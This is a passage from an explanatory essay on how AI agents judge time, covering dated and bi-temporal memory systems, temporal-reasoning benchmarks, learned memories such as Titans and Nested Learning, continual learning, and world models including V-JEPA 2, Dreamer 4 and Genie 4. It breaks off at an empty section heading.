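Premise 2 is false as a general claim about long activities. Agents have finished work that would take people days or years while badly misjudging how long it would take. In these cases, they could check their progress as they went, and nothing expired while they worked. A half-finished proof, for example, doesn't lose its value over a few days.

An accurate time estimate matters when a choice depends on it. Suppose Anthropic had given its agents two weeks to finish the Fermat proof and allowed them to prove a smaller theorem instead. On the morning of day 5, a plan that allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem alone would have been a good reason to give up on Fermat, yet the agents finished Mazur's theorem about half a day later. An agent that bids for paid work also needs accurate estimates. It will lose the job to a competitor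 if it quotes three weeks for an evening's work, and it will miss its deadline if it underestimates the time.

Ordinary software can handle many of the remaining cases. In the planning application, a calendar program can store the 14-day limit and wake the agent on day 10, because the council stated the limit. But nobody states how long to wait before chasing an official who hasn't replied, or when a supplier's silence means an order has gone missing. An agent has to judge from experience how long such things usually take, and none of the feats of 2026 required this judgment. The Fermat agents waited only for one another, and the platform notified them when a statement was ready.

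## What can memory systems add?

An agent that has handled nine planning applications can estimate how long the tenth will take only if it has a record of the first nine. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so it needs a memory system, meaning any mechanism that carries information beyond the context window. Some memory systems store text for the model to read later, and others change numbers inside the model as it reads.

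To support judgements about time, a memory has to hold what happened, when, in what order, and until when it stays true.

### A delivery promised in five days

Suppose a supplier tells a shop's agent on June 1 that a delivery will arrive in five days. The agent reads its notes on June 4 and again on June 7.

| Note | Read on June 4 | Read on June 7 |
|---|---|---|
| "The delivery will arrive in five days." | The agent expects it on June 9 | The agent expects it on June 12 |
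| "June 1: the delivery will arrive in five days." | The agent can work out that two days remain | The agent can work out that the date has passed |
| "Delivery pending. Valid June 1 to June 6." | Software can report that two days remain | Software can mark the note as expired |

The undated note produces a new wrong date each time the agent reads it. The dated note is enough if the agent knows today's date and does the subtraction, but models in the TicToc tests often ignored timestamps they were given. The third note leaves the comparison to ordinary software. An expired note doesn't prove that the delivery came, so on June 7 the agent still has to check the storeroom, the step that the failing agents in Vending-Bench skipped.

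*Time and Space* (2026), which proposes a memory system for personal assistants, also distinguishes a memory's timestamp from the period for which a fact holds. The timestamp gives the memory's age, but how much that age matters depends on the content.

### When a fact held and when the agent learned it

On June 3 the supplier postpones the delivery to June 8, but the agent doesn't read the email until June 4. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls the time when something happens valid time (here, June 3) and the time when the system records it transaction time (June 4). A memory that keeps both is bi-temporal.

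Zep, a commercial memory service, works this way. Its developers, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a graph in which each fact is a link between two things, such as an order and its delivery date. Four timestamps go with each fact:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked as out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery is due on June 6 | June 1 | June 3 | June 1 | June 4 |
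| The delivery is due on June 8 | June 3 | – | June 4 | – |

When a message arrives, a language model extracts its facts and uses the sending time to turn phrases such as "two weeks ago" into dates. It then compares each new fact with related old ones. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep marks the old one as ending when the new one begins, but keeps it in the graph. If a customer later complains that the agent was still promising June 6 on the afternoon of June 3, the record shows that the agent had not yet learned of the change.

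This depends on the model noticing the contradiction, and many facts expire without anyone saying so. Someone who mentions moving from Lisbon to Oslo has probably stopped going to a gym in Lisbon. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several recent projects on this problem. One, STALE, tests whether a memory system detects such implicit conflicts, and another, Memora, lowers a system's score when it relies on obsolete memories.

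*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) raises a different objection, that Zep ignores time when it searches. Zep finds facts by similar meaning, shared words and connections in the graph. It returns each fact with its date range, but a question about last week does not direct the search toward facts from last week.

### Tests of dates and order

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two speakers over many sessions. Another widely used test, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), hides the relevant statements among unrelated chats between a user and an assistant. According to *ContextFact* (2026), 321 of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions concern dates or the order of events, and 133 of LongMemEval's 500 require reasoning about time. Another 78 LongMemEval questions concern facts that have since changed.

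In LongMemEval, every session and question has a timestamp, so a system that finds the right session can subtract one date from the other instead of judging how long ago something happened. Finding the session is mostly what makes the task difficult. Wu and colleagues attached dates to stored facts and had a strong model work out which dates each time-related question referred to. Narrowing the search to those dates raised the share of relevant material found by 6.8 to 11.3 percent.

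In *TReMu*, Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025) tested dated notes and date arithmetic separately. They wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about LoCoMo's conversations. Their system summarises each session as a timeline, with events listed under the day they happened. If a speaker says on a Thursday that she went to a seminar "last Monday", the seminar goes under Monday. To answer a question, the model retrieves the relevant entries, writes a short Python program to do the calculation, and uses the output to choose an answer.

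The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered correctly.

| What the model used | Date of an event | Which event came first | Time between events | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 18.2 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| Whole conversation, reasoning in steps | 67.8 | 74.5 | 49.2 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary summaries, reasoning in steps | 51.1 | 49.0 | 26.5 | 41.7 |
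| Dated timeline, reasoning in steps | 83.3 | 78.4 | 58.6 | 71.5 |
| Dated timeline and Python | 84.5 | 81.4 | 68.4 | 77.7 |

Guessing would score about 22 percent overall, so GPT-4o did little better than chance when it answered directly. It did worse with ordinary summaries than with the whole conversation, probably because summaries leave out details that matter later. The dated timeline accounts for most of the improvement in placing single events. Python added only about 1 point there, but it added 10 points on questions about the time between events, which require a calculation.

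Newer systems build on these ideas. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) combines a timeline, a graph of entities and a store of documents, and searches all three at once. The timeline records when someone asserted each fact and when a later one replaced it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes Engram, which saves every conversation in full and later distils it into a bi-temporal graph, so that an agent can look up the facts as they stood on a given day.

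We can learn more about these systems from their designs than from their high scores on the two benchmarks. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers, some caused by faulty reasoning about time. A perfect system would therefore score about 94 percent, and a lead of a point or two near that level means little. The language model that usually grades the answers also accepted up to 63 percent of deliberately wrong ones. The common version of LongMemEval has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, which fits in a modern context window, so a model can pass it without a memory system.

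### Should memories fade by the day or by the message?

A store that only grows becomes harder to search, so many systems let old notes fade. *FadeMem* (2026) ties the fading to the calendar. A memory's strength is

$$v(t) = v(0)\, e^{-\lambda (t-\tau)^{\beta}}$$

where $t - \tau$ is its age in days and $\lambda$ is smaller for more important memories. The exponent $\beta$ is 0.8 for long-term memories and 1.2 for short-term ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, both kinds keep 90 percent of their strength after one day. After 30 days, the long-term memory keeps 22 percent and the short-term memory 0.3 percent. Using a memory strengthens it again.

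*DMF* (2026) rejects this approach and counts interactions instead. It argues that a user who pauses for an hour has supplied no new information, so the pause should not erase anything. The same messages then produce the same memory whenever they arrive, but the memory holds no trace of the pause.

The disagreement arises because fading serves two purposes. It keeps the store small, and DMF's count makes sense for that, since an assistant shouldn't forget a user's nut allergy because the user took a month's holiday. It also stops the agent from trusting old information, and for that real days matter, since the milk in the user's fridge will have gone off by the time they return. A single fading rule handles both badly. It would be better to count messages when deciding what to keep and use expiry dates when deciding what to trust.

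Recalling an old note perfectly can also be harmful. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents did a task and later faced another that depended on what they had learned. Without the earlier experience, they succeeded in 3 to 10 percent of the later tasks. Valid experience made the tasks feasible, but outdated experience helped much less, whether the agent kept it in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script. Even with outdated experience, the agents' first attempts contained the right details, such as the participants in a meeting, in 95 to 100 percent of runs. They failed because they relied on knowledge that no longer applied. Agents relied more on their experience of a tool when they had used it more often.

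### A memory inside the network

Learned memory works by changing some of the model's weights as it reads, rather than by storing text, so what the model has read affects how it handles later text. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) presents a well-known design, which adds a small network, the memory $\mathcal{M}$, to a model that otherwise attends only to recent text.

For each token $x_t$, the model computes a key $k_t$, which works like a label, and a value $v_t$, the content to store under it. The memory tries to produce the value when given the key, and its error is

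$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The memory then changes according to two equations:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$$\mathcal{M}_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

- $\nabla \ell$ is the surprise. It is the gradient of the error, meaning the direction in which changing the memory's weights would increase the error fastest. The equation subtracts it, so the error falls. The gradient is large when the token differs from what the memory would have produced. The factor $\theta_t$ sets how strongly it counts.
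- $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ is momentum, the surprise left over from earlier tokens. Text that follows a surprising event may matter even if it isn't surprising itself, and momentum makes the memory store some of it.
- $\alpha_t$ controls forgetting. At 0 the memory keeps everything, and at 1 it erases everything it held before.

Suppose a memory has a single weight that starts at zero, a token has a key of 1 and a value of 5, and $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The gradient is $2(0-5) = -10$, so $S_1 = 1$ and the weight becomes 1. If the same token arrives again, the gradient is only $-8$, but half of the earlier surprise carries over, so $S_2 = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$ and the weight becomes $0.9 + 1.3 = 2.2$. After the token arrives a third time, the weight is about 3.2.

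In a real Titans model, $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ depend on the token, so the network learns during training when to store and when to forget. Behrouz and colleagues report that it can handle more than two million tokens. The original description leaves some details of the architecture ambiguous, and *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the system partly to test the different interpretations.

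### Parts that learn at different rates

Titans has one memory, which changes as each stretch of text arrives. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose a chain of memories that change at different rates. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they compare ordinary language models to people with amnesia. An ordinary model's attention to the context responds to every token, and its weights never change after training. Nested Learning adds memories that change at rates between these two extremes.

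Each block of weights $\theta$ in the chain has its own interval $C$. It collects error signals as the text goes by and changes only at every $C$-th step:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{t=i-C}^{i} \eta_t\, f(\theta_t; x_t) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the error signal and $\eta_t$ sets the size of the change. A block with a small $C$ adapts quickly but also overwrites itself quickly, while one with a large $C$ changes slowly and retains what it has stored. If a fast block loses some knowledge, a slower one may still have it, and in some versions of the design that knowledge can return to the fast block.

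The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle and tested it on two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang. The model studied material on both languages in its context, one after the other, and then translated from each into English. A standard model translated much worse after studying the languages this way than after studying each one separately. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the standard model's scores for separate study.

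These memories are worse at retaining exact details. The researchers trained small models from scratch and tested whether they could find one number in 16,000 tokens of text. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, succeeded 94 percent of the time, while Hope succeeded 78 percent of the time. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention matched the transformer. Compression damages exact details such as dates, so they are better kept in a stored note.

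### Why a silent night changes nothing

In the Titans equations, $t$ is the position of a token in the text. Suppose a user writes "the parcel comes tomorrow" at 11 in the evening and sends the next message at 8 in the morning. The model receives no tokens in between, so it computes no steps, and $\mathcal{M}$, $S$ and everything else are the same at 8 as they were at 11. The forgetting term does not help, because it also applies once per token. The nine hours therefore cause no forgetting, though a long pasted document may cause a lot.

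The same is true of Nested Learning, which explicitly defines its unit of time, for measuring frequency, as one update over one data point. Nested Learning took inspiration from brain waves, which are measured in cycles per second, but the rates of Hope's blocks are in updates per token. A block that changes every 2,048 tokens changes about every 41 seconds while a model writes at 50 tokens a second, but only once a week if a user and an assistant exchange 2,048 tokens a week.

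Other learned memories share this property even when they include a clock. *Delta N-gram* (2026) describes an optional form of decay whose clock advances once per block of new text. At the tested decay factor of 0.99, a memory loses half its strength after about 69 blocks, whether they arrive in a minute or a year.

A written timestamp can get around the problem. Since $\alpha_t$ depends on the incoming token, a Titans model could in principle learn to forget more after reading "nine hours later". But then the harness supplies the elapsed time, and the memory only responds to text.

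### Putting real intervals into the equations

Researchers working on robots have a more direct solution, perhaps because a robot's surroundings change whether or not its camera delivers a frame. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) points out that a recurrent memory that does not receive elapsed time ends up in the same state after the same observations, however long they took. Its remedy is to let the memory drift between observations. If $h$ is one entry in the memory, $\mu$ is the value that the latest input suggests, and $\delta$ is the real time since the last update, the new entry is

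$$h' = \mu + e^{-\lambda\delta}(h - \mu)$$

where the learned rate $\lambda$ can vary with the situation. Say $h$ is 10, $\mu$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.1 per second. After 1 second the entry is about 9.0, and after 10 seconds it is 3.7. The length of the gap now changes the memory even if nothing else does.

The formula can't distinguish long waits, though, because the entry falls to 0.02 after a minute and is practically zero after two. If $h$ already equals $\mu$, waiting has no effect. A memory would need many entries with different rates to cover everything from seconds to weeks. A 2018 network called GRU-D already used elapsed time to control how fast its memory decayed. But these systems take sensor readings or other measurements as input, so they aren't evidence that a large language model would benefit.

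Supplying the time can also backfire. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), a simulated robot had to press a button a certain number of times after a light cue. In its training demonstrations, larger numbers came with longer cues, and the robot learned to judge the number from the cue's duration. Multiplying the timestamps in its memory by 1.5 raised the number of runs in which it pressed too many times from 15 to 38. The memory therefore held information about duration, but the robot used it as a shortcut in a counting task.

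### Does learning after release fill the gap?

The continuity version of the argument against general intelligence is that a model with frozen weights, like the agent that priced winter coats badly in September, can't learn from the consequences of its decisions. Updating the weights after release might seem to solve this.

A Titans memory works more like a very large context window than like years of experience. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up, states that once the system clears the memory, typically nothing it has learned carries over to a new context. The paper therefore calls the process memorization instead of training.

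Other projects make lasting changes to the model's weights. *CLaaS* (2026) updates them using feedback on what the model did after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities the model already had. To limit this, CLaaS replays experiences from earlier in the deployment. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) proposes testing for forgetting directly by writing twenty facts into a model one after another and checking after each whether the model can still use the earlier ones.

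*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to damage mostly in the output embeddings, the numbers the model uses to score each possible token. At each step, training makes the correct next token more likely and all other tokens less likely. If an English-language model trains on Korean text, many English tokens never appear as the correct answer, so each step makes them slightly less likely and no step reverses this. Adam, a standard training algorithm, rescales these small changes into full-sized ones.

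A one-line change to the algorithm removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. In a test with Korean, combining the change with replay of old data removed about 80 percent. Trying to repair the forgetting afterwards recovered less than 5 percent of what was lost. This is progress, but a system that updates itself every week for years would accumulate whatever forgetting remains.

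Changing the weights also creates an administrative problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to updating a released model is the loss of certification. Safety reviews, test results and approvals all refer to a specific set of weights, so they don't cover an updated model. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file.

But lasting improvement doesn't necessarily require new weights. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks. In one condition it worked continuously and kept its files and all feedback. In the other it made six fresh two-hour attempts, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs did better, so the agent was learning from its experience and not just benefiting from repeated tries.

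Stored records may suit the coat problem better than weight updates. To learn from January's unsold stock, a system has to connect it with a decision made four months earlier, and a dated record of the decision makes that connection easy to find. A weight update based on January's sales alone would not identify which decision to correct. Researchers still need to show improvement from outcomes that arrive after weeks or months. EdgeBench covers half a day, and Hope's language test covers material that the model reads in sequence without any real delay.

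Frozen weights therefore look like a weaker barrier than the continuity argument implies. A model with good notes can change its behaviour in response to past events, though it may not learn new skills as deeply as it would through training.

### Recalling a date and meeting a deadline

There is still no good evidence that a memory system improves an agent's estimates of how long its own work will take, or helps it finish work on time. The closest result is TReMu's 10-point gain on questions about the time between events, which came from date arithmetic on events in other people's conversations. Zep's evaluation covers recall and response speed. The tests of Titans and Hope cover language, retrieval and adaptation to new material. EdgeBench fixed the time available and measured work quality.

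Memory should help agents estimate how long their past runs took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents made much worse estimates when the transcript contained no time cues, so a memory that preserves timestamps would protect this ability when a harness shortens the history. For forecasts, the most useful record would be a simple log of predicted and actual times for earlier tasks. The log alone might not be enough, since people in planning-fallacy research made little use of their past experience until researchers prompted them to.

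Deadlines also require prospective memory, or remembering to act at the right moment. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) notes that remembering an intention does not guarantee acting on it in time. Its system, Pro-Memory, therefore separates keeping track of intentions from deciding when to act on them. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests prospective memory by adapting Virtual Week, a task that psychologists use with people. An agent goes through seven simulated days in text and must attend to an ongoing activity while carrying out errands at set times or after certain events. Some errands are rescheduled or cancelled, and some depend on information that the agent sees only if it checks.

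The shop's agent also needs this ability. Its notes may contain the correct due date for the delivery, June 6, but it will not notice that the goods are missing unless something, such as a scheduler in the harness, prompts it to read those notes on June 7.

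## What can learned world models add?

A scheduler can wake the shop's agent on June 7, and the notes can tell it that the delivery was due the day before. The agent still has to choose between waiting, chasing the supplier and ordering elsewhere, which means predicting what each choice would lead to. A world model is a learned model that makes such predictions. In symbols,

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

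where $s_t$ is the present state of the situation, $a_t$ is an action and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. Quanta Magazine traces the idea to a 1943 monograph by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik.

Suppose the shop has 10 bottles of olive oil, sells 3 a day, and can get more by express delivery in three days. If the agent orders today, the model predicts stocks of 7, 4 and 1 before the new bottles arrive. If it orders tomorrow, the model predicts that the shop will run out and lose two sales. The agent can reject the delay without trying it.

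Robots that plan with a world model usually repeat a loop called model predictive control:

1. Turn the latest observation into a state.
2. Propose many possible sequences of actions.
3. Apply $f$ over and over to predict where each sequence leads.
4. Choose the sequence that ends closest to the goal.
5. Carry out only its first action, then observe again and start over.

Observing again keeps the system from mistaking a prediction for a fact. In Vending-Bench, an agent predicted a delivery and, without checking whether it had come, tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived.

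### LeCun's proposal

In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun set out a design for machines that work this way. According to slides from Temple University, the design addresses how machines can learn about the world mostly by watching, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. It also addresses how they can plan at several levels of abstraction and over several time scales.

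To LeCun, planning means comparing actions by their predicted consequences. A language model picks each token using a set of probabilities, and nothing in that computation requires it to make such a comparison. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end.

LeCun also thinks that developers can't simply train video models the way they train language models. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) argues that the world is only partly predictable, so a model has to allow for many possible futures. A language model can easily do this by giving a probability to every token in a fixed list. A video model can't do the same for every possible image, because even a grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about $10^{9864}$ possible versions. A model that generates video also has to predict every detail, including ones that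 don't matter.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the future instead of a picture of it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper LeCun co-wrote at Meta, train one on video with parts hidden. An encoder $E$ turns video into lists of numbers. From the visible part $x$, a predictor $P$ has to predict the numbers for the full video $y$, and training reduces the error

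$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

which adds up the differences between the two lists. The encoder can leave out whatever nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. It could also cheat by giving every video the same numbers, which would make prediction trivial. To prevent this, the target comes from $\bar{E}$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the training step does not adjust directly.

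For longer plans, LeCun proposes stacking several JEPAs, as VentureBeat explains. The lower levels would predict the near future in detail, and the higher levels would predict further ahead in less detail. In the planning application for a house extension, a low level might predict what appears after the next click on the council's website, while a high level would predict that the council will ask a question and then decide.

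### Do language models already have one?

The opposing view is that language models learn a world model from text because it helps them predict the next word. Someone who follows a written chess game can guess the next move much better by picturing the board. A language model can also act as $f$ directly if someone describes a situation and an action and asks what will happen. Researchers have long disagreed about how much text alone can teach. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which specialists split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

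The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the evidence three years later in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* (2025). She found some signs of world models in networks trained on narrow subjects such as Othello, chess and mazes, but other evidence suggested that the networks relied on large "bags of heuristics". A network might follow hundreds of rules of thumb about which squares tend to be occupied after which moves, and usually be right, without representing the board as a whole. Mitchell concluded that there was still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

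That was in February 2025, and the long projects of 2026 make it hard to argue that language models cannot plan at all. But the agents that wrote the Fermat proof could try a step and let Lean check it, so they had little need to predict the result. A world model is more useful where trying is slow, expensive or irreversible, as when a kitchen robot would otherwise have to drop a hundred cups to learn how to hold one.

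Mitchell also complains that "world model" has no rigorous definition. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, distinguishes a model of what the world is like from one that can predict the world's possible future states. LeCun wants the second kind. Companies use the term more loosely. World Labs calls its *Atlas* (2026), which is unrelated to the ATLAS memory design, a "world model". It can turn photographs into 3D scenes and generate pictures from text, but neither task requires predicting what an action will cause.

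Mitchell suggests asking which questions a given model should be able to answer. For an agent with a deadline, useful questions would be what the situation will look like in ten seconds, when the paint will be dry, and whether there is still time to act. The equation at the start of this section can't be used to answer any of them, because it doesn't represent time in seconds.

### A step is not a second

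In $f(s_t, a_t)$, the $t$ counts steps. Assran and colleagues trained the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls a robot on video at four frames a second, so each step covers 250 milliseconds. The model does not receive the step length as an input. It learned how much things change between one frame and the next. With a camera running at eight frames a second, the model would predict that a rolling ball travels twice as far between frames as it really does.

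Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, make the interval $\Delta t$ an input:

$$z' = z + \tau\, d(z, a, \Delta t), \qquad \tau = \max(0,\ 5 + \log_{10}\Delta t)$$

Here $z$ is the current encoded state, $z'$ is the predicted state after $\Delta t$ seconds, and the network $d$ predicts how the state will change. When no time passes, the factor $\tau$ is zero and the state stays the same. $\tau$ grows slowly, from about 2.4 at 2.5 milliseconds to 3.7 at 50 milliseconds, which keeps very different intervals on a similar scale. The researchers used the logarithm because training failed on some tasks when they multiplied by $\Delta t$ itself.

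Nhu and colleagues tested their model on nine simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a tap. The simulator normally advances in steps of 2.5 milliseconds, and an ordinary world model learns only that interval. They instead drew a new interval between 1 and 50 milliseconds for each practice episode. With no extra practice, their model did better than the ordinary one when the interval was longer than usual. On the tap task, it still succeeded about 90 percent of the time at 50 milliseconds, 20 times the normal interval.

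Models trained only at a fixed interval of 10 milliseconds or more failed on all three tasks in that comparison, partly because widely spaced observations can miss fast movements. Capturing a vibration of 10 cycles a second, for example, requires more than 20 observations a second. Short intervals capture fast movements but waste effort on slow ones, so a mixture of intervals suits an arm that makes both.

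### Many short steps or a few long ones

An ordinary world model can predict further ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, but the errors then build up. Suppose a model predicts the position of a rolling ball. Each short step adds an error of 1 millimetre, and the situation magnifies any existing error by 10 percent, because a ball that is slightly off course drifts further off. After $n$ steps, the error is

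$$e_n = 1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^{\,n-1} = \frac{1.1^n - 1}{0.1}$$

After 20 short steps it is 57 millimetres, almost three times what simple addition would give.

Now suppose another model covers the same period in four long steps, each as long as five short ones. A long step is harder to predict, so say each adds 3 millimetres. Existing errors grow by a factor of $1.1^5 \approx 1.61$ per long step, and the total is

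$$3 \times \frac{1.61^4 - 1}{1.61 - 1} \approx 28 \text{ millimetres}$$

or half as much. The long steps stop being better when each adds more than about 6.1 millimetres, which is the error that five short steps build up between them. Long steps therefore help only if the model can make one large prediction more accurately than it can chain together several small ones. They can also skip over something important, such as a wall that the ball hits halfway through.

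A model that takes the time interval as an input can use both short and long steps. Nhu and colleagues' model predicts 30 milliseconds ahead in one step, while a model with a fixed step of 2.5 milliseconds needs 12. They also compared their model with MTS3, a hierarchical world model with a fast level and a slow level, where each slow step is a fixed multiple of the fast step. MTS3 did worse, especially at long intervals, though the two models learned from different data.

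A system can also choose the length of its steps. In *TARC* (2025), a robot picks both an action and the number of steps to hold it. A robot that can make 50 decisions a second and hold an action for up to 10 steps can slow to 5 decisions a second when little is happening and speed up when precision matters. Training penalizes every decision, so the robot learns to decide only as often as it needs to.

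These methods work with intervals from a thousandth of a second to about one second. For the planning application, the useful step is "wait for the council's decision", and nobody can say in advance how long that step is. A model that predicts only the next state could correctly forecast that the council will approve the plans and still be useless for booking a builder. It would have to predict the duration as well:

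$$(\hat{s}', \hat{T}) = f(s, a)$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the time until the new state arrives, ideally as a range. If past decisions took between six and eleven weeks, the agent could tell the builder not to come in week eight. Adding levels to a world model does not supply $\hat{T}$ unless the training data include real durations.

### V-JEPA 2: a quarter of a second ahead

The robot experiments in *V-JEPA 2* are the clearest current example of planning with LeCun's approach. The paper trains an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trains a smaller network on under 62 hours of robot video to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm moves. It tests the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

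The robot receives a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a different place. The planner generates 800 movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the encoded photograph. It then generates similar movements, and repeats this ten times before the arm moves. The table compares the planner with Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations. Each figure combines ten trials in each laboratory.

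| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup it is holding | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box it is holding | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at picking up a box and moving it than at just grasping it, though the longer task should be harder. The extra photographs it received for the longer task may have helped, and with 20 trials some of the difference could be luck.

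The longer task consisted of 18 actions. People divided it into three stages and supplied a photograph for each: the hand holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. In the comparison with reported planning times, the planner looked only one step ahead, or a quarter of a second of the video it learned from. Assran and colleagues say planning further ahead is hard because errors build up and the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. With only ten choices per step, there are 10 one-step plans and 10,000 four-step plans.

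The planner also took 16 seconds to choose each action, so 18 actions required almost five minutes of planning, during which the cups and boxes stayed still. A version using Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes per action even though it evaluated only a tenth as many movements, and it never completed the longer task. This supports LeCun's case for predicting summaries instead of pictures, though his own team ran the comparison and had to adapt Cosmos to a job it was not built for.

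In a separate test, V-JEPA 2 predicted what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action about 40 percent of the time, better than earlier systems. Its accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

### Dreamer 4: seventeen minutes of play

Generative models can also support planning, despite LeCun's doubts. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without ever playing it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the previous version, notes that experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. That version learned by playing, over as many as 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of recordings in three stages:

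1. The world model learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The researchers extended it to predict which action a player would take and whether a given task had been achieved.
3. The agent practised inside the world model, which generated the imagined game as it went along.

To keep errors from growing, the designers added a little noise to the past frames, so that the model learned to cope with small mistakes in its own output. They also trained it to predict clean, compressed frames, because another common target caused small errors that accumulated in long videos.

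Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, or about 17 minutes at the game's normal 20 steps a second. But the world model uses only the last 192 frames, which cover just under ten seconds. When the agent practises, a reward $n$ steps in the future counts for $0.997^n$ of its full value, so a reward about 12 seconds away counts for half and one a minute away counts for less than 3 percent.

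Dreamer 4 can therefore finish an activity about a hundred times longer than its memory. This is probably because it receives a label for its current task, which breaks the job into shorter parts, and because the game keeps the tools the agent has made. Like the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, it does not need to predict the whole project. Dreamer 4 is the first agent to get diamonds from recordings alone, but that does not mean it gets them reliably.

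### Genie 4: about a minute

Google released Genie 4 in October 2026. It generates a world that a user can walk around in and change with typed requests. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced in November that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives the limit as "around a minute of continuous interaction". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), cites the technology site The Verge for a limit of two minutes, twice as long as the public trial of Genie 3 allowed. The NeurIPS conference abstract *Genie 3* described that earlier model as consistent for minutes at 24 frames a second.

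A generated world can be consistent without being accurate. Genie is consistent if a house is still there when the user looks back at it, but a planner needs to know whether a real house would be there. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects drift over time, that the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and that scenes with several characters interacting remain difficult. A model that generates a world in real time is also slow for planning, since trying out ten one-minute plans in turn would take ten minutes.

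Genie 4 also relies on language models for anything complicated. If a stove catches fire in a generated kitchen, smoke should come first, then sprinklers, then people reacting. According to the Chinese report, Gemini 3.8 Flash plans such sequences while the simulation runs. In a robotics trial, Google DeepMind had the language model Gemini 4 Argon write a plan with many steps, then fed the steps to Genie 4 as captions. The language model does the long-range planning in this system because the world model can't, whereas LeCun argues that language models need a world model in order to plan.

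### LeCun's company

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company has $1.03 billion in funding, and papers from his associates in May gave a proof about the JEPA approach but found that current models remain brittle. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, describes two results from October. A robot planner improved the success rate of the same type of arm that V-JEPA 2 controlled, and a JEPA with 109 million parameters beat a language model over 600 times its size. In both cases, the researchers designed their own tests and did not include a leading language model.

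AMI had published papers but no downloadable model, and LeCun hoped for industrial use in 2027, according to FutureSearch. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads world models at AMI, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". LeCun's claim that world models will overtake language models is still a forecast.

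### Planning for the moment the action lands

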